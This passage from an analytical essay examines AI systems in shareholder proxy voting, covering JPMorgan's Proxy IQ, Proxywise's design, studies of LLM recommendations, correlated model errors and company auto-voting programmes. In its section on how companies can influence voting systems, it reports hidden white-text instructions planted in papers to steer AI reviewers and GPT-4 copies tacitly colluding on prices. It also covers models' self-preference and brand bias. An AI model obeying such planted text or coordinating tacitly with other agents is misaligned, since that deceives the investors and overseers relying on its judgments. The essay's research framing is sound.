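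The people who decide JPMorgan's votes at American companies may review only in-house research, and Proxy IQ presumably supplies much of it. But J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) says the stewardship team added seven people in 2025 and ended the year with 31, which suggests that the firm does not mean to take people out of voting altogether.

Proxy IQ could matter a great deal to JPMorgan's active votes but may have little to do with its index fund votes, which are the ones a control loop would depend on. At the end of 2025 JPMorgan managed about $4.25 trillion in active strategies and $0.59 trillion in passive ones. Its rules also let it hand a vote to an outside voting service when only certain index portfolios hold the shares, and it hands over every vote for one group of index strategies.

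The 2026 voting season offers little evidence of the system's effects. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that the final results largely continued established patterns. Carter and colleagues measured the gap in support between items that ISS backed and items it opposed at S&P 500 meetings. That gap should have narrowed if AI systems had drawn many investors away from ISS. It widened from 26 to 28 percentage points for executive pay plans and narrowed only slightly, from 13.3 to 12.6 points, for directors in uncontested elections.

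These averages cover all investors, and JPMorgan alone could hardly have moved them. If it held 2% of the votes at every company and went from always voting with ISS to ignoring its recommendations, the gap would narrow by just 2 points. Contested elections would be a better test, but there were fewer to study. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026) report in *2026 Proxy Season Review* that the number of activist campaigns fell sharply.

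### From the filing to the recommendation

JPMorgan has published little about how Proxy IQ works, but a start-up called Proxywise AI has described its own system in detail. *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, by Koster, Kaltenböck and Bos, explains a design that starts from the investor's written policy. Two of them founded the company and the third advises it, so they are describing a product they have an interest in selling.

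An investor's policy might oppose directors who miss more than a quarter of board meetings without good reason. The software first turns this policy into a rule with a threshold (25%) and an exception (a good reason). When a company files its proxy statement, the software lists the items on the ballot, sorts them by type and finds the passages relevant to each rule, such as the attendance record. It can also search the company's other filings, the web and the investor's notes from past meetings with the company.

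The analysis then runs in two stages. In the first, the software collects the evidence and works out which rules apply, without taking a position. In the second, it recommends a vote. Koster and colleagues separate the stages so that an early conclusion won't affect which evidence the software picks. Each recommendation comes with the rules the software applied and word-for-word quotations from the filings.

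If a director missed a third of the meetings and the filing gives only "personal circumstances" as the reason, the policy doesn't settle the vote. The system then marks the item for review and lists the points a reviewer should consider. The reviewer decides and records a reason, which the system can save as a precedent for similar cases.

Koster and colleagues estimate that about 10% of items need this kind of judgement. At that rate, a team the size of JPMorgan's could manage those items. If 3,000 meetings had ten items each, the software would send people 3,000 of the 30,000 items, or about 100 for each of the 31 team members, compared with nearly 1,000 each without the software.

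In the first step, Proxywise's software drafts the voting rules, including what counts as a good reason for missing meetings, and flags ambiguities for staff to resolve. If staff accept the draft without reading it, they let the software determine the policy as well as the votes.

Proxywise tested its system in 2026 with one large asset manager and one asset owner (an institution, such as a pension fund, that invests its own money). Both ran it alongside their existing process. The recommendations tended to favour shareholder proposals more than the institutions' past votes had, often because the written policies were general. A policy that "supports transparency", for example, seems to favour almost any proposal that asks a company to publish something. Koster and colleagues say they correct this by adding examples and checking the system against past votes.

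### How much the software decides

AI voting systems range from research tools that leave every vote to a person to software that could cast votes with nobody looking.

| Role of the software | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and summarises facts | Decide every vote | Glass Lewis's Climate Intelligence platform |
| Recommends a vote on each item | Accept or reject each recommendation | Proxy IQ, if staff follow JPMorgan's rules |
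| Settles routine votes under a written policy | Decide the cases it sends them | Proxywise AI's design |
| Decides and casts every vote | Nothing after the set-up | No clear example |

Some systems are hard to classify. Proxy IQ would belong in the third row if staff let it settle every vote that JPMorgan's policy fixes in advance. Wells Fargo also adopted an AI-enabled voting tool in early 2026, according to Carter and colleagues. Directors' Institute's *Data-Driven Governance* reports that the tool runs on technology from Broadridge, a company that handles much of the paperwork for shareholder voting, but neither source explains who has the final say over the votes.

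One product can also fit several rows, depending on how the customer uses it. Glass Lewis plans to offer AI-powered, client-specific recommendations in 2027. A client that studies them belongs in the second row, but one that turns on automatic submission and never opens a ballot is effectively in the fourth, whatever Glass Lewis's own analysts do.

*AI and the Fiduciary Test*, by Glass Lewis executives Brutian and Beigi (2026), argues that human review is better when experts design the rules, monitor the process and can overrule the result than when people check the software's finished output. In their view, the first approach produces "a record of judgment" and the second "a record of approval". Glass Lewis sells the first kind of system, but the distinction is useful for judging whether a vote has an active human principal.

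Their example of a hard case is the sale of a medical device company. Investors with more than a third of the shares opposed the deal, so the board opened a "go-shop" period, in which a company invites rival bids. The board contacted 21 parties, received no offers, and presented this as proof that the price was fair. But under the terms, the original buyer would see any rival bid in full within one business day of the period's end and then have four days to respond. Rivals therefore had little reason to bid, and Glass Lewis recommended voting against the sale.

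Brutian and Beigi say that an AI system extracting data from filings could not have reached this conclusion, because doing so takes experience of how bidders behave. They do not test this claim, which was more plausible for the data-extraction tools of a few years ago than for the best models of late 2026. Those models could probably spot the problem if asked whether the terms would discourage rival bidders. A system that only checked whether the board had held a go-shop would miss the problem.

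The most prominent official case for AI voting came from Daly of the SEC, speaking for himself and not for the Commission. In the text of his January 2026 speech published by CLS Blue Sky Blog, he imagined an AI agent that reads hundreds of proxy statements, compares them with a manager's values and recommends votes "pretty much, for free". He insisted that AI should not replace human judgement. He said managers would have to train the agents and review their output, and the process would have to be transparent, open to audit and consistent with the manager's duties to clients.

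Daly did not say how much review would be enough, and the savings from using AI depend on that. Checking one recommendation in twenty takes little time, but checking all of them properly would bring back much of the work the AI was supposed to remove. Earlier in the speech, he had questioned whether a manager who routinely follows a proxy advisor's standard recommendations, without doing any analysis itself, has made a "reasonable inquiry" into what its clients want. The same question applies to a manager who routinely follows an AI system, although the manager has a better answer if the system applies a policy the manager wrote with its clients in mind.

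Japan's rules may leave less room for routine automation. Brutian and Beigi note that under the country's stewardship code, revised in June 2025, investors should assess proposals case by case rather than use their voting policy as a mechanical checklist.

### A language model with ISS's rules

Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, tested whether AI systems can apply a written policy correctly, using Llama 3.3, a language model that Meta released in December 2024. They collected 5,185 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021 that management had either opposed or declined to take a position on. They gave the model each proposal, along with the sponsor's supporting statement and the board's reply. They told it to act as an analyst at a proxy advisory firm, to use only information from before the date of the proxy statement, and to answer "For" or "Against" without explanation.

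The model agreed with ISS on 71.7% of the proposals. Agreement rose to 75.0% when Lee and Souther added ISS's published guideline for each type of proposal. They concluded that AI can reasonably act as a proxy advisor on shareholder proposals when it has detailed criteria to apply.

A program that always answered "For" would have beaten the model's first score, because ISS supported 74.1% of the proposals. The model was weakest at spotting proposals that ISS opposed. Without the guidelines, it agreed with only 280 of ISS's roughly 1,340 recommendations to vote against.

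The apparent gain from the guidelines also comes from a change in the sample. The second test excluded 619 proposals for which ISS had no matching guideline. In the first test, the model had agreed with ISS on only 42.8% of these. Without them, its score in that test would have been about 75.6%, slightly higher than its score with the guidelines. ISS generally opposed the proposals that had no guideline, so it must have supported more than 77% of the others, and always answering "For" would have beaten the model in the second test too.

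Guidelines made a much bigger difference to another model, Alibaba's Qwen3. It agreed with ISS on 31.7% of proposals without them and 66.3% with them, a rise far too large for the change in sample to explain. How much a written policy changes a model's votes therefore depends on the model.

Agreement with ISS is an imperfect measure of skill because ISS doesn't always follow its own rules. In several early years, it opposed some proposals of a kind that its guidelines supported without exception. The rules have also become vaguer. The share of guidelines for these proposals that required case-by-case decisions rose from about 15% in 2010 to nearly 45% in 2021. The model agreed with ISS least often under those guidelines.

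Lee and Souther also asked whether the model's disagreements with ISS contained useful information. Among proposals that ISS backed, shareholder support averaged 40.2% if the model also recommended voting for them and 33.9% if it didn't. Among those that ISS opposed, the averages were 12.9% and 9.2%. The pattern held after they accounted for the type of company, sponsor and proposal. It also held in most of their tests on mutual funds that departed from ISS on more than 5% of their votes, which presumably make their own voting decisions. The model's recommendations seem to contain some information about what shareholders wanted that ISS's recommendations don't.

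ISS opposed proposals that the model supported at a rate of 19.9% at companies that disclosed hiring a governance consultant, who would normally be helping management, compared with 12.3% at other companies. Lee and Souther don't attribute the difference to the consultants, since a company that hires one probably lobbies in other ways as well. But the difference suggests that companies can persuade ISS by means that don't appear in the filings. A phone call can't influence a model that uses only the filings, though a well-written board statement could.

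Lee and Souther left out director elections and proxy contests, the votes that matter most to a control loop. They also used a model that is now two years old and asked it to answer without reasoning first. Newer models follow written instructions much better, so the 75% figure is a poor guide to what a manager could build today.

### A model trained on share prices

Agreement with ISS would be a bad target if ISS's advice were poor. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (Bakker, Couvert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to recommend whichever result would raise a company's share price. The system combines decision trees with a neural network. Its inputs include figures such as the company's profits, size, debt and governance score, plus the proposal's topic and sponsor. It is not a language model and does not read the arguments on either side.

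For each proposal, the system predicts how the share price will move if the proposal passes and how it will move if the proposal fails. If it predicts a rise of 0.4% in the first case and a fall of 0.2% in the second, it recommends voting for the proposal. Both predictions are of "abnormal returns", the part of a share's price movement that broader market trends don't explain, measured over the three days around the vote.

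Bakker and colleagues studied only close votes because, when everyone expects a proposal to pass, the share price already reflects it and doesn't move on the day of the vote. Comparing proposals that narrowly pass with those that narrowly fail is also close to a randomised experiment, because the difference between 51% and 49% support is mostly luck. The researchers trained the system on earlier votes and tested it on votes from 2020 to 2024.

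Shares did better when the result of the vote agreed with the system's recommendation, and the difference was larger in closer votes.

| Distance from the passing threshold | Votes | Difference in abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 points | 2,053 | 0.47 points |
| Up to 10 points | 816 | 0.76 points |
| Up to 5 points | 388 | 0.97 points |
| Up to 2.5 points | 181 | 1.51 points |

The difference averaged 0.97 percentage points across all six tests, or about $126 million for a company worth $13 billion. Most of it came from losses when shareholders voted against the system's recommendations. In votes within 10 points of the threshold, shares fell by 0.56% when shareholders went against the system and rose by a statistically insignificant 0.19% when they agreed with it.

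Companies where the vote agreed with the system also had faster growth in profitability, sales and productivity a year later. Bakker and colleagues report an even larger gap in returns, reaching 13 percentage points after 180 trading days, among the closest votes for which the system predicted the biggest differences. It is hard to believe that a single vote could have such a large effect, especially since many votes are only advisory, and the gap may reflect other differences within a small group of companies.

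Results that agreed with ISS or Glass Lewis had no such advantage. But ISS no longer sells its recommendations to academics and Glass Lewis never did, so Bakker and colleagues used another researcher's estimates, which infer the advice from how institutions voted. Errors in those estimates would make the advisors look less useful than they are. The focus on close votes could also distort the comparison. Management's proposals usually pass easily, and those that end up near 50% often do so because ISS opposed them. ISS backed only 20% of the management proposals in this sample.

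The system supported just 22% of all the proposals, even fewer than ISS. A rule of always voting no would therefore have agreed with it 78% of the time. Testing that rule on the same votes would show how much of the advantage came from judging individual companies and how much from opposing most proposals.

An investor also can't know for certain before a meeting which votes will be close, so Bakker and colleagues trained a second model to forecast the results. In 81% of the close votes, it correctly predicted whether the proposal would pass. When the researchers selected proposals by forecast instead of by result, most of the differences remained statistically significant.

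The most important finding for boards is that the system frequently recommended voting against management in close votes on directors and executive pay. Bakker and colleagues expect investors who followed its advice to challenge sitting directors more often. A control loop can keep boards in place only if voters are easy to satisfy. If index funds adopted a system like this one, managements might find it harder to protect one another than under today's human stewardship teams, which support most directors.

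### The leanings that models start with

A language model's own opinions can also affect a ballot where the written policy is vague. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2025) surveyed ten models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. They used the same surveys on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues that other researchers had given to human investors, and each model answered every question 100 times.

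The models gave environmental and social issues more weight than professional fund managers did. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how much these issues affect a company's value, the models' average rating was 2.84 and the fund managers' was 2.29. A third of the fund managers said they would not give up any return for environmental or social benefits, an answer none of the models gave.

The models also agreed with one another much more than people do. American retail investors' forecasts of long-term returns typically differed from the average by 4 to 5 percentage points, while the models' forecasts differed by less than one. Switching to another developer's model made little difference, even when the developer was in another country.

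Lee and Souther's results show less uniformity when models vote on real proposals. Without guidelines, Llama supported about 87% of them. Qwen3 probably opposed most, since a program that always answered "Against" would have agreed with ISS 25.9% of the time, close to Qwen3's 31.7%. The two models' rates of agreement with ISS differ so much that the models must have given opposite answers on at least 40% of the proposals. Models that express similar values in a survey can evidently vote very differently, perhaps because one sides with company boards more often than the other.

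An investor that doesn't know which way its model leans could cast votes its clients wouldn't want. In its December 2026 guidance, the SEC said that a manager's duty of care requires a reasonable understanding of each client's objectives. Testing a model on a few hundred past ballots would reveal a strong leaning before it affected any votes, which is one advantage of software over a new employee.

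Human review may not remove an AI system's leaning, because the reviewer can adopt it. Li and Yu examined more than 36,000 reports by stock analysts from 2023 and 2024, using software that detects AI-written text. After analysts began to use AI, they became more positive about companies with high ESG scores. The analysts chose when to start using AI, so something else may have changed their views. Still, the analysts put their own names to their conclusions and had more time for each company than a stewardship employee has for each ballot.

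A preference for ESG proposals wouldn't help companies choose one another's boards, and it would annoy many managements. A preference for certain kinds of director, such as incumbents or people who have run large companies, would matter more. Li and Yu's surveys asked the models about beliefs, not about candidates, so they can't show whether the models have such a preference.

### When many investors use the same few models

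Cheap analysis could improve shareholder voting, because expense is the main reason so many investors don't read ballots. Koster and colleagues say their system can analyse a ballot within hours of the filing. A small fund family that now follows ISS's recommendations on nearly every vote could write its own policy and have software apply it to every company in which it holds shares. Investors who followed different policies would also no longer all repeat ISS's mistakes.

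Fund managers might start sharing the mistakes of a language model instead. Suppose nine managers with equal stakes decide a board contest because the other shareholders are evenly split. Each manager uses an AI system that picks the worse slate 10% of the time, and a slate wins if at least five managers back it.

| Models in use | Chance that the worse slate wins |
|---|---|
| Nine, with unrelated errors | 0.09% |
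| Three, each used by three managers | 2.8% |
| One, used by all nine | 10% |

As with proxy advice, errors mostly cancel out unless the managers share them. If all nine managers used a single model, they could have careful staff and sound policies and still see nothing wrong with their own systems, because each system is equally accurate in every row of the table. Several real models would do worse than the table suggests, since Li and Yu's surveys show that models from different developers can express the same view.

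An investor may not realise that it is using the same model as other investors. Proxywise runs on models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, and other vendors could easily do the same under their own brand names. In December 2026 Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, urged managers to rely less on any single source of voting advice, by which he meant proxy advisors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). A manager could follow his advice by buying from three vendors and still get all its recommendations from one model.

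So far, voting seems to be growing less concentrated. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) describes a "fracturing" of the voting blocs that companies used to rely on to forecast results, and Marchis-Mouren and Lapore also found that influence over votes had become more fragmented. Political pressure and the decline of standard advice explain much of this. AI systems were too new in 2026 to have had much effect either way.

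Customised policies don't prevent shared misreadings of a filing, just as they don't correct an error in Glass Lewis's data. An investor could catch some of these errors cheaply by running each ballot through two developers' models and sending staff the items on which they disagree. This check would still miss any error that both models make.

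## How companies can influence the systems that vote on them

If several voting systems make the same mistake, companies gain power from it only if they can cause it on purpose. The argument's fourth premise is that index funds' votes depend on the companies whose boards are up for election. Companies might influence those votes through what they publish, through the business they give fund managers and proxy advisors, or through an AI model that they share with the voter. They can also collect votes themselves. Most of these methods help a management keep its own board. But for companies to control one another, new management at company A would have to be able to change company B's board.

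### What the voting system reads

Companies write most of the documents that a voting system analyses, including the proxy statement. In a board contest, the company and its challengers also publish letters and press releases. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati tested how AI systems respond to this material. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity to act as proxy advisors and recommend a vote in contested board elections from 2023 to 2025. They repeated the same questions at different times and from different places.

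| | Share of contests |
|---|---|
| Gemini backed the board | 23% |
| Average of the four AI systems | 37% |
| Perplexity backed the board | 41% |
| Glass Lewis backed the board | 55% |
| ISS backed the board | 56% |
| The board kept every seat | 59% |

In the remaining contests, the AI systems backed the challengers' candidates or a mixture of the two slates. Perplexity sided with companies most often and Gemini least often. If the 37% is a simple average, ChatGPT and Claude must have been close to Perplexity's 41%, which makes Gemini the outlier.

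These results are discouraging for a management that hopes to stay in office by persuading an AI system. The companies had published their case in these contests, yet all four systems supported the challengers, at least in part, more than half the time. But the elections were already over when Estin and colleagues asked the systems about them. Finding the result online might have biased a system towards it, which would have favoured boards, while finding that a company's shares had done badly since the vote might have biased it towards the challengers.

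The recommendations were also unstable. In 38% of the contests, a system changed its vote at least once when Estin and colleagues repeated the question. This makes any single answer hard for a company to control, but the company can ask a model the same question thousands of times, which it could not do with an analyst at ISS. It could draft 50 versions of a letter, run each through the popular models and publish the one that wins most often.

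Press releases made up nearly a third of the sources the systems cited, compared with 6% for leading business publications. Many of the releases appeared on automated websites that reprint them for individual investors, and the systems seemed to give these sites some of the credibility of independent reporting. Estin and colleagues found no sign that the systems stopped taking in releases after a certain number, and suggest testing whether companies should "flood the zone" with more.

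The share of citations shows what the systems read, which may not be what changed their votes. Measuring influence would require adding or removing a press release and asking the question again, which Estin and colleagues don't report doing. The reason the systems gave most often was the recommendation of ISS or Glass Lewis, which appeared in more than half of the responses. But the systems backed boards much less often than either advisor did, so they can't simply have been copying the recommendations.

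The three researchers work for Kekst CNC, a communications firm. Kekst CNC's *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (2026) advertises the firm's experience in defending companies against activist investors, and names as its research partner Five Blocks, which manages reputations on search engines and AI systems. Both firms would gain business if companies believed they had to write for machines, and the finding that AI favours activists could also frighten boards into hiring them. The researchers' summary gives percentages but not the number of contests, so readers can't judge how much of the difference between systems is due to chance.

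The test covered general-purpose AI products that had not been given an investor's voting policy. A large index fund manager would more likely build a system that applies its own rules to official filings, as Proxywise's design does, and could stop it from searching the web. Estin and colleagues reply that even these systems will probably run on one of the major models, and that most smaller institutions will use the public chatbots.

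In a blog post on the research, Ervine (2026, *Proxy Voting*) points out that AI is also affecting uncontested elections and votes on pay. In an uncontested election, the company's account of itself is often the only one, so a flattering account could have more effect, although most of the directors would have won anyway.

A company could also write instructions that only software would notice. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers at 14 institutions had hidden instructions in their papers, for example in white text, telling AI reviewers to give favourable reviews. Doing the same in a proxy statement would be riskier, because the filing stays on the public record, challengers have a strong motive to search it, and American law prohibits winning shareholders' votes by misleading them.

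All of this mainly helps a company with votes on its own board. To influence the vote at B, A would have to publish something about B, such as a complaint as an important customer. This would be easier if the voting system judged sources poorly, because A could spread its criticisms through dozens of minor financial websites. But B would respond, and its other customers might too. A would have a much better opportunity if the voting system requested reports from trading partners, but neither Proxywise's published design nor JPMorgan's guidelines describe such a system.

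### Pension clients and consulting fees

Many fund managers also run pension plans for the companies whose boards they vote on, and losing a client can cost them far more than casting a bad vote. If a company moved a $1 billion pension plan to a rival, a manager charging 0.04% would lose $400,000 a year. That is a hundred times the extra fees it would earn each year by making a $1 billion stake in the company 1% more valuable.

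Researchers have disagreed about whether business ties with a company change how fund families vote. Davis and Kim (2007), in *Business Ties and Proxy Voting by Mutual Funds*, used some of the first voting records that American funds had to publish. Fund families with more pension business sided with management more often overall, but no more often at their clients than at other companies. Cvijanović, Dasgupta and Zachariadis (2016), in *Ties That Bind*, studied votes from 2003 to 2011 and found that a fund family was more likely to side with management at a company that gave it business, even after they accounted for ISS's recommendation and the size of the family's holding. The effect was significant only for shareholder proposals, and it was stronger in close votes.

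The second study had more years of data, and its pattern makes sense because a company has little reason to call in a favour over a vote it will win easily. But favouritism towards a client protects only that client's management, so it doesn't let companies govern one another.

Davis and Kim's result describes a more collective effect. If a manager with many pension clients is lenient toward every board, each company's business helps protect all the others. That still wouldn't give the companies control over one another, because new management at A couldn't use this general leniency to remove B's directors. New management could threaten to move A's pension plan unless the manager voted against them, but such threats would be dangerous to make, and neither study looked for them. A manager's duty of loyalty also requires its clients' informed consent to any conflict of interest, according to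 the SEC.

An AI voting system could weaken the influence that companies have as the fund manager's pension clients. Software can't favour these clients if it has no information about who they are, whereas an employee might learn this from the sales team. But the people who write the software's voting policy do know, and they could make the policy more lenient towards all companies.

Proxy advisors have a similar conflict. In a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Lee and Souther write that both ISS and Glass Lewis sell consulting to companies whose ballots they assess. Both say they keep the two businesses apart, but they disclose too little about their clients for outsiders to check. Lee and Souther found a link between governance consultants and ISS's recommendations, but the consultants may not have been ISS or Glass Lewis, so the link doesn't show whether the firms keep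 the businesses apart.

*Outsourcing Corporate Governance* (Tao Li, 2018) looks at how ISS's recommendations changed when Glass Lewis began to cover the same companies. ISS became less favourable to management, which Li interprets as evidence that its corporate business had biased its advice and that competition reduced the bias. The two firms still dominate the market, so there may be room for more competition.

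A company that buys consulting, like one that awards pension business, mostly gets help with its own shareholder votes. Consulting would be more useful as a way for companies to control one another if a single supplier sold management software to companies and voting software to their shareholders. Even then, one company would need a way to make the supplier act against another, which might be an equally valuable customer.

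### When the voter and the company use the same model

Now that Anthropic and Alphabet are listed, a voting system may have to assess the board of the company that built its model. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason for concern. Some of its 660 test prompts check for "brand bias", a tendency to favour the developer's own products. Kran and colleagues tested models from five companies and found this bias in some of them.

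Praising a developer's products is very different from supporting its directors. Still, a fund manager could easily avoid the risk by using another developer's model to vote on that developer's ballot, much as BlackRock has an outside firm recommend votes on BlackRock's own shares. If the bias did affect the vote, it would help Anthropic's or Alphabet's management stay in office. A developer would gain power over other companies only if it trained the model to favour particular directors at those companies, which would still have no power over the developer's board.

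A model may also judge text written by a copy of itself. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 to rate summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries above those by other models and by people, although human judges considered the summaries equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew stronger, which suggests that recognition helps cause it.

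If the same thing happened in voting, a company might gain votes by having the fund's model write its proxy statement. The challengers could do the same, and the advantage would disappear. The outcome is less clear if the model had also run the company for a year. Its copy at the fund might approve of closing a factory because it would have made the same decision, and the challengers couldn't change that by having the model rewrite their letter. A model's preference for its own writing style is only weak evidence that it would also favor its own decisions.

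Neither kind of influence lets one company direct a fund's votes at another, because company A's choice of model doesn't affect how the fund's model evaluates company B.

AI-run firms could gain real control over one another if their models coordinated. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. They told each copy to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The copies couldn't send one another messages, but each could see the others' past prices. They settled on prices well above the competitive level, and their written plans often mentioned avoiding price wars. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed the prices a lot.

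If a voting system relied on companies' reports about one another, AI managements might likewise come to exchange good reports without anyone proposing it, because each would expect a company it criticized to criticize it in return. This channel meets the test for mutual control, since a bad report from one company could also lead to another company's directors losing their seats.

Tacit coordination is harder in voting than in pricing. In the simulation, the models had hundreds of rounds in which to learn, with the results shown after each one. Most boards face election once a year, and funds publish their votes months afterwards, so A's management would struggle to learn whether its report had made any difference. But companies that trade with one another every day could reward or punish each other in many other ways, such as changing prices or delivery times.

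None of these experiments involved shareholder votes, but one that did would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could have several models run simulated companies that report on one another, and have another model vote on the companies' boards. They could then change the aims of the model running company A and see whether company B got a different board.

### Votes that companies collect for themselves

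Companies can secure votes without influencing a voting system if shareholders agree in advance to vote with the board. In September 2025 the SEC's staff cleared the way for ExxonMobil to offer individual shareholders a standing instruction to follow the board's recommendations in all future votes. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Grants No-Action Relief for Auto-Voting Program for Retail Shareholders* (2025), joining is free and voluntary. Members receive a yearly reminder and can cancel the instruction or override it on any vote. They can also exclude special situations such as contested board elections and mergers.

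The idea predates ExxonMobil's programme. The SEC asked for comments on it in 2010, when it was known as client directed voting, according to the law firm Skadden. It appeals to companies because most individuals don't vote, and those who do tend to support the board. At ExxonMobil, 90% of individual investors supported the board's recommendations over five years, according to BCLP's *SEC staff authorizes use of standing voting instructions by retail shareholders* (2025).

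ExxonMobil's figures give a rough idea of what such a programme could do. Of every 100 shares, individuals own about 40 and vote 10, with 9 for the board and 1 against. Institutions own the other 60 and would cast about 46 votes, given turnout of roughly 77% (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*). Suppose a rival slate challenges the board, and some of the 30 individual shares that normally go unvoted are enrolled in the programme with instructions covering contested elections.

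| Unvoted shares that join | Institutional votes needed to defeat the board |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| 3 of 30 | 62% |
| 15 of 30 | 75% |
| All 30 | 91% |

All 30 are unlikely to join, but if half did, the challengers would need three quarters of the institutional votes. This assumes that the individuals who already vote would support management as often in a contest as they usually do, which may not be true. Debevoise's *From Persuasion to Enrollment* (2025) describes the programme as turning generally passive shareholders into "a management-aligned voting bloc" and predicts that campaigns against boards will become more expensive.

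Goldman Sachs had an obvious reason to follow. According to Hunter, about a third of the votes cast in 2025 opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives, while holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote. If all those holders had backed the board, the opposition would have fallen to a quarter. The bank plans to offer its programme to current employees and former partners, who hold more than 7.6% of its stock, and to other individuals.

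The SEC's *The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (2026) sets out the promises the staff relied on when they accepted the plan in September 2026. Shareholders will still receive the proxy statement and can override any vote. Goldman will not make enrolment a condition of employment or let it affect pay or promotion. Without that last promise, employees might feel that they had to vote for their own bosses.

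Tesla received its letter the next day. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* that the company can cast enrolled votes as soon as it files its final proxy statement, before shareholders have received it. Enrolled shareholders can change their votes afterwards, but few people reverse a decision they didn't notice. Tesla also described "hubs", run by brokers, where investors could join many companies' programmes at once. An SEC official wrote that any company running its programme in the same way could rely on Tesla's letter.

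The SEC's staff confirmed in guidance on 8 October that companies need not offer any instruction other than following the board. The investor James McRitchie called the approved design "blatantly one-sided" and argued that people should be able to set instructions based on priorities such as climate or executive pay. EconoTimes' *As You Sow Presses Robinhood To Expand Proxy Voting Choices* (2026) reports that another critic, the shareholder group As You Sow, has taken its complaint to one of the brokers.

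As You Sow and a coalition of religious investors had already asked the SEC in September 2025 to withdraw ExxonMobil's letter. The coalition's *Request for Reconsideration and Rescission of No-Action Letter* (ICCR, 2025) describes the programme as casting votes for management until shareholders opt out, but this is true only of shareholders who have chosen to join. In *Florida City Pension Fund Sues ExxonMobil Over Retail Voting Program*, the law firm Cooley recalls that it has called parts of the campaign misleading. McRitchie's objection is harder to answer, since a company that only wanted higher turnout could offer a choice of voting instructions.

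A court could still find that the programmes break SEC rules. Those rules normally limit a proxy to the next annual meeting, but the programmes' instructions have no end date. SEC staff said only that they would not recommend enforcement, and staff statements have no legal force, according to the SEC's own guidance to fund managers.

Two Florida pension funds are trying to get such a ruling. City of Hollywood Police Officers' Retirement System's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) accuses ExxonMobil's directors of breaching their duties to shareholders and violating federal law. Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Mobil Shareholder Sues Board Over Automatic Voting Program* (2025) quotes the complaint's charge that the directors want to "weaponize retail shareholder apathy". In August 2026 a judge in New Jersey sent the case to Texas because its connection to New Jersey was too weak, according to Law360's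 *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting Program Suit To Texas*.

The other fund sued in December 2025, and its law firm, BFA, lists *Boca Raton Police and Fire Fighters' Retirement System v. Exxon Mobil Corp* as pending. In a February filing, BFA (2026) called ExxonMobil's request to pause the case a delaying tactic that would let the 2026 vote go ahead first. Hunter reports that companies made little use of these programmes in the 2026 season, so 2027 may provide the first real evidence of their effect.

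A separate proposal could make the collected votes more valuable. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would give companies more freedom in voting the proxies they hold on proposals that don't appear in their own materials. Shareholders could withhold that power over their shares, but they would have to make the effort.

ExxonMobil's programme excludes shares that registered investment advisers vote for clients, unless the SEC decides otherwise. This is the programme's most important term for the index fund argument, because it stops the nurse's fund manager from using the programme to hand her votes to ExxonMobil. The manager can still adopt a policy of supporting the board. Even without the index funds, the programme helps management by increasing the number of votes the board can count on before the funds vote.

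Index funds could also use standing-instruction programmes for their own elections. Sullivan & Cromwell expect investment companies to be interested in whether the SEC's position covers votes on the funds' own shares. If it does, savers could give a standing instruction to support the fund's trustees, who are among the few people with authority to take voting decisions back from software.

A programme that follows the company's own board can't produce mutual control. A shareholder might protect 50 managements in one visit to a broker's hub, but each management would receive votes only on its own directors. The October guidance also allows programmes in which members follow a third party's recommendations, subject to some conditions. Suppose company A's programme followed the advice of company B's management, and B's followed the advice of A's. Each management would then direct a block of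 votes on the other's board. If the conditions allowed it, this would be the most direct route to mutual control, and it wouldn't need index funds or an AI voting system. But human shareholders would have to sign up, and they could leave at any time.

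## Human checks that remain

Activist investors, founders, courts, lenders and governments can all remove a board or limit what it does, and managements that had learned to influence the votes on one another's boards still couldn't influence them. The argument's fifth premise is that none of them steps in. Some have to watch a company closely before they can act, and acting can be expensive.

### Index funds against ExxonMobil's board

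In 2021 index funds helped to replace part of ExxonMobil's board. Engine No. 1, an investment firm, thought the company was preparing too slowly for a world that burns less oil, and nominated four candidates. It held 0.02% of the shares, according to Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021). BlackRock voted for three of the four and Vanguard for two, and together they owned about 14% of the company (ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock and Vanguard Played Key Roles in Exxon's Shareholder Proxy Vote* (2021)). According to the fund manager Federated Hermes, the vote produced three new directors.

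Other investors helped, including several large public pension funds, but Fortune (2021) reported that the largest institutional holders decided the result. If BlackRock and Vanguard had moved their 14% from a challenger to one of the board's candidates, the margin between those two candidates would have changed by 28% of the shares.

People almost certainly decided how BlackRock voted on ExxonMobil's directors. *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) explains that BlackRock thought the company's strategy was inadequate for a low-carbon economy and that its directors knew too little about the energy industry. BlackRock then named the experience that each of the three candidates it supported would bring. A fund manager can't easily choose three of four challengers by applying a general rule, though it can oppose a whole board that way.

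The contest also shows why few investors take on this job. For every $100 billion of ExxonMobil's market value, a 10% rise in its share price would have earned Engine No. 1 $2 million and the other shareholders nearly $10 billion. Activists usually buy larger stakes for this reason, which limits how many companies they can challenge at once.

### Whether challengers still win

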